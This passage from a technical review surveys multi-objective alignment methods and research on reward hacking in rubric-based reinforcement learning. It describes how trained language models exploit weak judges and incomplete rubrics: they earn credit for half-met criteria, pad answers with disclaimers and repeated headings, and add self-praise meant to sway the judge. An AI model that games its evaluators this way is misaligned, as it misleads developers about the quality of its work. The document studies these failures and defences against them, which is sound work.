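Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. Before the second and third rounds, they also collected new prompts by trying to provoke harmful answers. The share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness. If the scale works as it does in chess, the final model would be judged more helpful than the original in about 89% of comparisons.

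These gains came from three rounds of new data as well as from the limit, so a comparison with fixed weights is more informative. The researchers trained policies on the reward minus a weighted cost, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Weights of 0.5 or less put too much emphasis on helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more put too much on harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

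In theory, a fixed weight close to the final λ could produce much the same policy. The researchers tried no weights between 1 and 2, so a better-tuned sum might have narrowed the gap, but Safe RLHF would still have removed the need to search for a weight.

The limit applies to the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two.

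The average cost can also stay below zero when a rare response is very harmful. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49. Harmless answers about gardening could offset dangerous medical ones in the same way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the limit on the average. HC-RLHF requires the policy to be safe with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text.

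### Asking for particular attributes

A limit still produces a policy with one balance between objectives. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, wanted users to be able to change the balance, and objected that RLHF builds in values that users can't control. Their method has three main steps:

- Train a model to predict attribute ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, from human labels.
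- Use it to label a large collection of existing prompts and responses.
- Train a language model to reproduce each response, given the prompt and the response's ratings.

The last required step trains the model by ordinary imitation, without reinforcement learning. Bad responses are useful too, because they carry low ratings and the model can learn from them what to avoid when a user requests high ones. An optional fourth step generates new responses and trains the model on them. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter predictor to label nine attributes, then trained a 70-billion-parameter model for about two passes through the data.

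A user could ask for a correctness of 4 and a verbosity of 1, but nothing in the training forces the response to match. *HelpSteer2* addresses this with SteerLM 2.0, which uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each response should be:

P(response | attributes, prompt) ∝ P(attributes | response, prompt) × P(response | prompt)

Suppose the model would normally write three replies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the predictor gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 of matching the request. The products are 0.05, 0.18 and 0.06, and dividing each by their sum gives target probabilities of about 17%, 62% and 21%. SteerLM 2.0 samples several replies and trains the model towards these targets.

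The published comparisons are hard to interpret. Nvidia reported a score of 655.75 for a SteerLM model on the Vicuna benchmark, against 612.75 for a LLaMA model trained with RLHF, but the SteerLM model had 43 billion parameters and the LLaMA model had 30 billion. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text. That version differed from the original in several ways, so the problem may not be inherent to the method.

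SteerLM has become a baseline for newer work. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trains a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations in which each prompt begins with a list of attributes and their levels. It compares this model with one whose conditioning signals come from the replies.

### Choosing weights when the model is used

A user who asks for a specific level of each objective may request an impossible combination, such as a complete explanation in five words. Directional Preference Alignment, which Wang, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets the user specify a tradeoff instead. The user gives a direction, which is a list of weights, one per objective, whose squares add up to 1. During training, the policy receives many directions, writes several responses for each, and learns to imitate the responses with the highest weighted sums of scores.

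Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for brevity, and another scores 0.7 and 0.5. With the direction (1, 0), the first wins by 0.9 to 0.7. With (0.8, 0.6), the second wins by 0.86 to 0.78. The policy trains on examples with both directions and learns how its answer should depend on the direction. It has to cover many tradeoffs with one set of parameters, and training requires a scorer for every attribute.

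Rewarded soups, introduced by Ramé, Couairon and colleagues in 2023, postpone the choice in another way. The developer trains a separate policy for each reward, all starting from the same model, and then averages their parameters:

parameters of the new policy = sum of (weight × parameters of each policy)

If a parameter is 0.20 in a policy trained for accuracy and 0.40 in one trained for clarity, averaging them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.25. The averaged policy, unlike a random mixture of the two, can write a single reply that is fairly accurate and fairly clear. However, averaging is not guaranteed to produce this compromise, and policies whose parameters have moved far apart may combine badly.

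With ten criteria, the developer needs ten training runs, but can then try any set of weights without further training. Generating each answer takes no more compute than it would with one ordinary model. *Conditioned Language Policy* instead trains one steerable model for several objectives, so the developer doesn't have to maintain a model for each tradeoff.

A steerable policy also has to respond correctly when the weights change. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on simulated city planning, where a policy receives the weights as an input and divides resources among competing needs. It separately measures how good the range of tradeoffs is and how closely the policy follows the stated weights. One type of network greatly improved the range, but the researchers found that this was in tension with following the weight on each objective. They didn't study language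 models, but a steerable chatbot might similarly offer many good compromises and still give the wrong one when a user asks for more caution.

### Protecting the worst-off group

When people disagree, a developer can keep their preferences separate too. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each. It then trains the policy to maximise the average reward of whichever group is currently worst off:

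maximise the lowest, over all groups, of (average reward for that group)

In the earlier example of the chatbot that advises students on college admissions, suppose 80% of users are high-income students, who value its advice at 5 without information about the Pell Grant and at 4 with it. The low-income students value it at 0 without the information and at 10 with it.

| Policy | High-income students | Low-income students | Lowest | Average over all users |
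|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never includes it | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Always includes it | 4.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Includes it 45% of the time | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Pooled comparisons would again favour the first policy. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this, but it chooses the third policy over the second. High-income students, the worst-off group under the second policy, gain half a point, while low-income students lose more than five points and the average falls.

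The result also depends on how high each group's scores are relative to the others'. If the high-income students' scores were all five points lower, their comparisons would be the same, but they would be the worst-off group whenever the chatbot mentioned the grant, so the policy would never mention it. Comparisons within a group can't show which set of scores is right, so the developer has to make the groups' scores comparable before the lowest one can identify the worst-off group.

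### The cost of building one weighting into a policy

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) asks when it is better to leave the weights out of training. A developer could instead keep the original model, generate several responses to each prompt, and select one using whatever weights apply at the time.

Gans starts from the usual RLHF objective, the reward minus a KL penalty. With β as the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

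new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

As β shrinks, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest reward, so it rarely writes a different response that another set of weights favours. Gans proves that, for a small enough β, the trained policy does strictly worse under those other weights than a system that selects the best response afterwards.

The three replies from the previous section, which scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for completeness and clarity, show how large the loss can be. Suppose the original model writes each reply equally often, and the developer trains it with weights of 0.7 for completeness and 0.3 for clarity. The last column shows what happens if clarity later turns out to matter more.

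| System | Average reward with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Average reward with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Light training, β = 1 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Hard training, β = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Selection afterwards | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the new weights, hard training leaves the policy worse than the original model. Gans calls this kind of loss a "capability tax" and recommends a stronger penalty when the weights may change and selection isn't practical.

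The theorem assumes ideal selection, in which the system can perfectly score every response the model might write. Real systems score only a sample. If the original model writes an excellent response 1% of the time, 16 samples will include one only about 15% of the time. Training can make such responses common, and the developer does it once instead of generating and scoring 16 responses to every question. Gans accepts that training the weights into the model can be better when computing time is short, and he proves that it helps when the reward is accurate and the objective stays the same.

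The argument is theoretical, but it gives a useful rule: scorers should estimate probabilities, and the threshold should account for how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a safety model estimates the probability that a reply is acceptable. If showing a bad reply is nine times as harmful as withholding a good one, the system should show only replies with a probability of at least 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If showing a bad reply becomes 99 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the safety model doesn't need to change. Training the model with the first ratio built in could blur the difference between 0.90 and 0.99, and changing the threshold later could not restore it.

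### Learning several objectives from comparisons

Most of these methods need to know which score belongs to which objective. In July 2026, Drago and colleagues examined how much of this a system can learn when people only compare options and may call them incomparable. Their model gives each of the four possible answers a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With d objectives, the scores are:

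- First option better: half the sum of its leads on all objectives
- Second option better: minus that amount
- Equivalent: a constant, α
- Incomparable: γ × √d × the standard deviation of the leads, plus a constant, β

The standard deviation is large when the options have different strengths. With two objectives and invented values of α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model gives these probabilities:

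| First option's lead on accuracy | Lead on clarity | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| +2 | −2 | 13% | 13% | 21% | 53% |

Even with unlimited comparisons, the system can't learn which objective is accuracy and which is clarity, because swapping them changes none of these probabilities. This is a minor problem with two objectives, since a person can look at some examples and tell which objective is which. The comparisons also leave uncertain how strongly the objectives conflict, so the system may find only part of the range of good tradeoffs.

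With three or more objectives, the problem is much worse because infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same data. Suppose the first option leads by 1 on accuracy, trails by 1 on clarity and ties on warmth. The model would predict the same answers if that option led by about 1.15 on accuracy and trailed by about 0.58 on both clarity and warmth, because the sum and the spread are unchanged.

The system can still recover the sum of the objectives, so it can find the best policy for equal weights. With three objectives, the guarantees weaken as the weights become less equal, and Drago and colleagues say they become vacuous with more than three. They illustrate the theory in a simple grid world. Other models of how people compare options might do better, but rubrics often have seven or more criteria, so for language models it seems much safer to ask raters about each criterion by name, as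 Dai and colleagues did.

### Who makes the remaining choice

All these methods require someone to make a value judgment. In Safe RLHF, the developer has to choose the limit on average cost. An average cost of −1 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers, so a developer who will accept one harmful answer in a thousand has to measure that rate separately and adjust the limit until the policy meets that target.

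Steerable models leave some of the choice to users. This makes sense for length or tone, which mainly affect the person asking, but it is riskier for safety. Nvidia lists toxicity among the attributes that users can set in one SteerLM model, and a control that lowers toxicity can also raise it. A developer can restrict the control's range, but this takes that part of the choice away from users.

Users may also choose badly. Gans cites a 2023 study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system, but many overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. He suggests that simple recommendations or a few broad categories could make such information easier to use. A chatbot developer might offer "brief" and "detailed" settings instead of nine sliders, and choose the weights for each.

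## How trained models exploit judges and incomplete rubrics

A policy can earn a higher rubric score in two ways without writing better responses. The judge may credit it for something it didn't do, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Suppose a reply to the man on warfarin says only "take care when mixing medicines." A judge that accepts this as a warning about bleeding has made a mistake. Another reply might give the warning correctly and then add three false claims about ibuprofen. If no criterion covers false claims, even a perfect judge would give it full marks.

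A better judge stops models from exploiting the judge's errors, but not from exploiting gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work at Scale AI, as do Gunjal and colleagues, and the two teams share some members.

### Two training judges and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from Li and colleagues' RubricHub collection. They did two runs per subject, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. One run used gpt-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and the other used the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

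The reference panel consisted of three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They marked the policy's responses against the same criteria, but their marks did not count toward the reward. Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority verdict.

| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
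|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

The panel and the training judge score the same responses against the same rubric, so any difference between their scores comes from the judging. To look for faults in the rubric, the researchers also had the panel compare responses without seeing the rubric.

### The exploitation rate

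An ordinary average obscures what the policy learns during training, because it includes criteria that the policy met from the start. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at newly credited criteria, those that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. They counted a credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it.

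exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

Suppose the judge newly credits a reply for warning of bleeding (weight 5) and for offering a safer alternative (weight 3). If all three panel members accept the first credit and reject the second, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The measure is cautious because it counts only unanimous rejections, so the rate would be zero if only two members rejected the second credit.

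| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of what the policy seemed to be learning was false credit. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the false-credit rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

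The rate is a share, so it can also rise because real improvements become rarer while the number of mistakes stays the same. A harmless explanation is unlikely, though, because the training judge's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, and the policy eventually got worse on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 judged its responses against physicians' criteria.

| Training step | HealthBench, weak training judge | HealthBench, strong training judge |
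|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Even the policy trained with the weak judge finished well above its starting point. However, it lost about a fifth of its earlier gain, and its training score did not reflect the loss.

It is harder to say how much exploitation remained with the strong judge. The researchers compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 criterion marks per subject, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. In medicine, the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.2, the weak judge scored 76.3, and the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9. The panel members did about as well as the strong judge, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's own mistakes.

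### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had failed in each case, without mentioning the topic, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into three kinds of error. The examples below are invented replies to the parent whose two-month-old has a fever.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the reply contains |
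|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Urges medical care today and explains why the baby's age matters | Urges care today, without the explanation |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that 38.5 °C is a fever at this age | "A doctor should look at this temperature" |
| Accepting something similar | 29.4% | Says not to give the baby ibuprofen | "Be careful with medicines" |

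The judge's most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting responses that met only one half of a two-part criterion, even though its instructions explicitly said that a response must meet every part.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. As training went on, the policy produced more responses that triggered the same mistakes, and it doesn't seem to have discovered new kinds of tricks.

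This suggests that a developer could easily reduce these errors by splitting a criterion such as "urges care today and explains why the baby's age matters" into two, so that the judge scores each part separately. Splitting wouldn't help with implied or merely similar content, which together make up almost two-thirds of the cases.

### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Having three expensive models mark every criterion at every checkpoint costs a lot. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric.

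At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric in its instructions and writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds each response with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

Suppose a response has a log-probability of −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is −0.4, so each token is on average about two-thirds as likely without the rubric (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them, the gap moves towards zero.

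The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, both stopped improving partway through training, while the training judge's score continued to climb. The researchers also checked that the responses written with the rubric in view didn't get worse, since that could also have closed the gap.

These responses were much better than anything training achieved. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained policy at 0.75 when it could see the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded about 0.38 without seeing it. The policy could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were, and training taught it to meet only some of them without being told.

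Stopping training at the gap's peak worked well, but the benefit was small. Across three policy sizes, it lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak. The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric, because its target is responses written to satisfy that rubric.

### When the judges follow the rubric correctly

To study the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with the final medical policy from the strong-judge run on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

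The paper's detailed counts leave out ties and give slightly different figures, 86% and 82%. On 304 of these 432 prompts, or 70%, the trained policy won when the responses were judged with the rubric, and the original model won when they were judged without it. The panel also rated both responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
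| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made the answers more complete and worse in every other respect. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The two kinds of failure can add up. The researchers used GPT-5.4 alone, without rubrics, to compare all four runs. In its ratings, policies trained with the weak judge lost 2.26 points of overall quality in medicine and 1.65 in science, while those trained with the strong judge lost 0.95 and 0.31. A better training judge therefore prevented much of this loss, but GPT-5.4 still rated the original model higher in every run.

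"Rubric-free" is a slightly misleading name for the second comparison. The judges received no criteria specific to the prompt, but their instructions named five general qualities, including conciseness. The judges also had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so a policy that writes long lists was likely to lose. The result is best read as a conflict between two standards. The second seems closer to what a patient would want, but nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred. The researchers' comparison with human experts covered only marks on individual criteria.

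The conflict was milder on HealthBench. With the physicians' criteria, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of the prompts that didn't end in a tie. When it judged without those criteria, it preferred the original model on 57%. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward adding material and rarely penalize adding too much. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics by what they require.

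| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
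| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Things to include account for 90.2% of the weight, and errors or unwanted content for 8.6%. This is because the facts that a good answer about fever should contain are easier to list than all the ways an answer can be wrong, padded or off topic. HealthBench is somewhat more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, partly because its physicians also wrote criteria that subtract points.

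Safety disclaimers improved the most, by almost 35 percentage points. A policy can add "consult a healthcare provider" to any answer, but it needs medical knowledge to state the correct dose of a drug.

The researchers compared answers to the same prompt from eight points in training to see whether meeting more of these criteria went with making more mistakes. Meeting more of the criteria about things to include correlated with length (0.53), the number of factual claims (0.44) and, more weakly, the number of false claims (0.20). It did not correlate with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). This suggests that the longer answers contained more errors because they made more claims, while each claim remained about as reliable.

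None of this proves that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Comparing each prompt with itself removes differences between easy and hard prompts, but not the effects of other changes during training. Responses grew longer and rubric scores rose in the same period, so they would correlate even if a third factor drove both. Mahmoud and colleagues name a controlled experiment as a next step, which would train two policies on the same prompts and give one of them rubrics with more weight on errors and padding. They ran each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals don't cover differences between training runs.

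### Removing criteria at random

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published Rubric Dropout, a way to make judge errors harder to exploit without using a better judge. This work also comes mainly from Scale AI, with co-authors at four universities. Again, gpt-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge on test questions unlike the training data.

Training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics in the usual way at first raised both judges' scores on HealthBench-Hard. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the reference judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. By the end of the science run, every response reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated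 headings and placeholder lists.

Yang and colleagues blame the fixed rubric. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy can open every answer with a bulleted summary and collect the points at every step. Their remedy changes one line of the reward function. At each step, the program ignores a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three:

reward = weight of kept criteria that the response meets / weight of all kept criteria

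All responses to a prompt are scored on the same kept criteria, and the program selects criteria again at the next step. This needs no extra calls to the judge.

An invented example shows why dropping criteria at random might work. Two responses each lead their group by 6 weighted points on the full rubric. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second leads by one point on each of six criteria. If the program drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, both responses keep an average lead of 3 points. But the first one's lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second one's lead has a standard deviation of about 1.2. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a noisier signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and haven't shown that it accounts for their results.

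The table gives the reference judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Medicine, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

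In medicine, the largest model ended up slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with the full rubric, probably because too few criteria remained to cover the task.

The science results look convincing because dropout helped at every size, but the medical results are less certain. The 4-billion-parameter policy has the largest medical gain, from 23.2 to 26.2, but the researchers ran only this setting twice, and the second run scored 23.1, which is no gain. Almost every other figure in the table comes from a single run.

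Dropout also delays the decline more than it raises the best result. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 with the full rubric and at 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a reference judge could stop training near the peak and get most of the benefit. In science, the dropout runs still lost 16 to 18 points after their peaks, compared with 21.5 points for the full rubric.

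A second version, Block Dropout, deals with criteria that repeat one another. If a rubric asks for clear organisation in three different ways, dropping each criterion with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. Yang and colleagues report that this beat ordinary dropout in both subjects at every size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain again depends on the repeated setting, where Block Dropout scored 25.9 against 23.1 for ordinary dropout in the later pair of runs, but 25.1 against 26.2 in the earlier pair.

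All these runs used a weak training judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, switching the judge to gpt-oss-120b almost eliminated the late decline on HealthBench. Nobody has yet shown whether dropout helps a policy trained with a judge of that quality. Dropout also can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks, and it could weaken a vital one, because a reply that omits the bleeding warning isn't penalized on steps where that criterion is dropped. Yang and colleagues mention exempting such criteria from dropout but haven't tested this.

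### A replication with known weaknesses

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities reproduced this kind of hacking independently of Scale AI in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary experiments, nobody knows all of a judge's weaknesses or the true quality of a response, so the researchers added a weakness of their own. They gave responses a normal rubric score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and tracked the two parts separately.

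In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its normal score stalled or fell. It learned this sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses, presumably because training then encouraged the feature and good responses together. In the other two settings, the policy didn't learn to collect the bonus during the run.

The experiment confirms that a judge's bias can be enough to derail training, but not how often real judges have biases this large, since the researchers chose the size of the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the point where the hacking began. It found that point more accurately than general-purpose coding agents did, which could help developers who can't see which part of a score is undeserved.

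### Penalties for known failures

Once developers know how a policy is cheating, they can penalise that behaviour directly. Rubicon's developers noticed their policy praising its own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant," which could persuade a judge that the advice was relevant. A criterion that subtracts points for self-praise removes the incentive to do this.

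In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) added criteria of this kind when training models to follow complex instructions. When they removed these criteria, the policy tended to write overlong responses or include odd artefacts that misled the judge. Its answers were more coherent and relevant with the criteria in place. They describe this analysis as qualitative and don't measure how much hacking the criteria prevented.

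They do give figures for a related choice, whether to reward a model only for meeting every criterion or for the fraction it meets. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 58.1 on their benchmark with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 with the fractional one. In tests by Huang and colleagues, however, vetoes did worse than weighted sums. The apparent conflict may arise because the benchmark consists of explicit instructions, and a user who gives several usually wants the model to follow all of them. An all-or-nothing reward also gives no credit for meeting only the easy criteria, though the fractional reward did better in one of the benchmark's three categories.

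Negative criteria made no difference for Gunjal and colleagues and lowered the HealthBench score for Li and colleagues. The contrast may arise because He, Li and colleagues targeted tricks that were already known, whereas the language models that wrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues had to guess in advance what would go wrong. In the RARE experiments too, criteria about faults worked best when a model wrote them after seeing the policy's responses.

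The choice of benchmark may also affect the results. HealthBench puts about three-quarters of its weight on what an answer should include, so a policy that learns to leave out doubtful or irrelevant material could write better answers and still score lower.

### Revising the rubric during training

A fixed list of penalties covers only the tricks developers already know. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) look for new tricks while the policy is training. This is another Scale AI project, and Rezaei also worked on the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

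One of their examples asks how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One response says this and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another also says this but adds an unnecessary fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, although the first is more useful. The difference becomes obvious only when someone reads the two responses side by side.

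Their method does this before each update:

- The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the original policy or the policy from the previous step.
- OpenAI's o3-mini compares them in pairs and writes criteria for differences that the rubric misses. Its instructions tell it to look for what separates helpful responses from "those gaming the system."
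- The program merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria, and scores the responses on the original and new criteria together.

The researchers give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The update that training makes then differs from the ideal update by at most

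(a factor that depends on the policy) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

If the rubric lacks two criteria with weights of 5 and 2, adding the one with weight 5 reduces the upper limit on the error from 7 times the factor to 2 times. The actual error might not shrink in proportion. The argument also assumes that each new criterion belongs on the complete list. If o3-mini generates a bad criterion, it adds an error that the formula doesn't include.

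Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and 1,864 expert science and mathematics problems, all with rubrics written by people. Revising the rubrics improved results by up to 8% compared with leaving them unchanged, on tests that included AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and a multiple-choice science exam. It also raised scores on held-out prompts whose rubrics contained none of the new criteria, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to satisfy o3-mini. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from preventing hacking, because new criteria can also reward useful content that the original author forgot.

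*DR Tulu* also changes its rubrics during training, but for a harder task. Its policy is a research assistant that searches the web, opens pages and cites a retrieved passage for each claim. A rubric writer can't know in advance what these searches will find. Citations also give the policy another way to look thorough, and its instructions prohibit citing filler text. The method did worse than fixed rubrics when Tian and colleagues adapted it to video scripts, but that task involved no searching, so the result may be weak evidence about research assistants.

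### Attacking the rubric before training

Revising a rubric during training requires calling another model at every step, and the policy may already have learned to exploit a weakness by the time a new criterion addresses it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such weaknesses before training. The researchers are from several universities and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, and are independent of Scale AI.

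Their system, RubricArmor, repeats an attack and a repair for up to seven rounds:

- An attacker writes a response that should earn full marks despite a serious fault.
- A judge marks it against the rubric. If it does earn full marks, a second judge checks that the fault is real and serious.
- A repair agent rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are intact.

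In one example, a response says that Paris is the capital of France and that France's capital is in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives it full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics written directly from the prompt ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, those from *Chasing the Tail* 74.0%, and those from RubricArmor 77.1%. Both parts of the attack contributed, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to include a fault. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

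The gains were smaller when the initial rubrics were better. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 62.1% to 73.6% when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% when the stronger GLM-5.1 wrote them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used rubrics for 2,000 real user requests to train three small policies. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length.

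| Policy | Before training | *Chasing the Tail* rubrics | RubricArmor rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

*Chasing the Tail* won the other two comparisons, which both used the 7-billion-parameter policy and no correction for length or style. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that their rubrics discourage padding. The inference is reasonable, but the margins in the two losses were only 0.35 and 0.06 points.

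One model serves as the attacker, the second judge, the repair agent and the reviewer, so any fault it can't recognise will remain after every round. The attacker also gets only a few attempts at each rubric, whereas a policy in training writes thousands of responses and receives a reward for each one. Tracking the policies with a reference panel as training continued would show directly whether the repaired rubrics still work under these conditions, but the researchers didn't do this.

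## Whether the criteria measure quality

RubricArmor can repair a rubric only if a language model identifies a high-scoring response as bad. Showing that a rubric is incomplete requires a standard outside the rubric, which most rubric training lacks. A criterion remains an unverified proxy for quality until someone compares it with such a standard.

A developer or a language model decides what a good response should contain. A judge checks whether responses contain it, and training makes responses that do more common. The developer then reports a higher score, often from another judge with another list of criteria. Nobody in this process has shown that meeting the criteria makes a response better.

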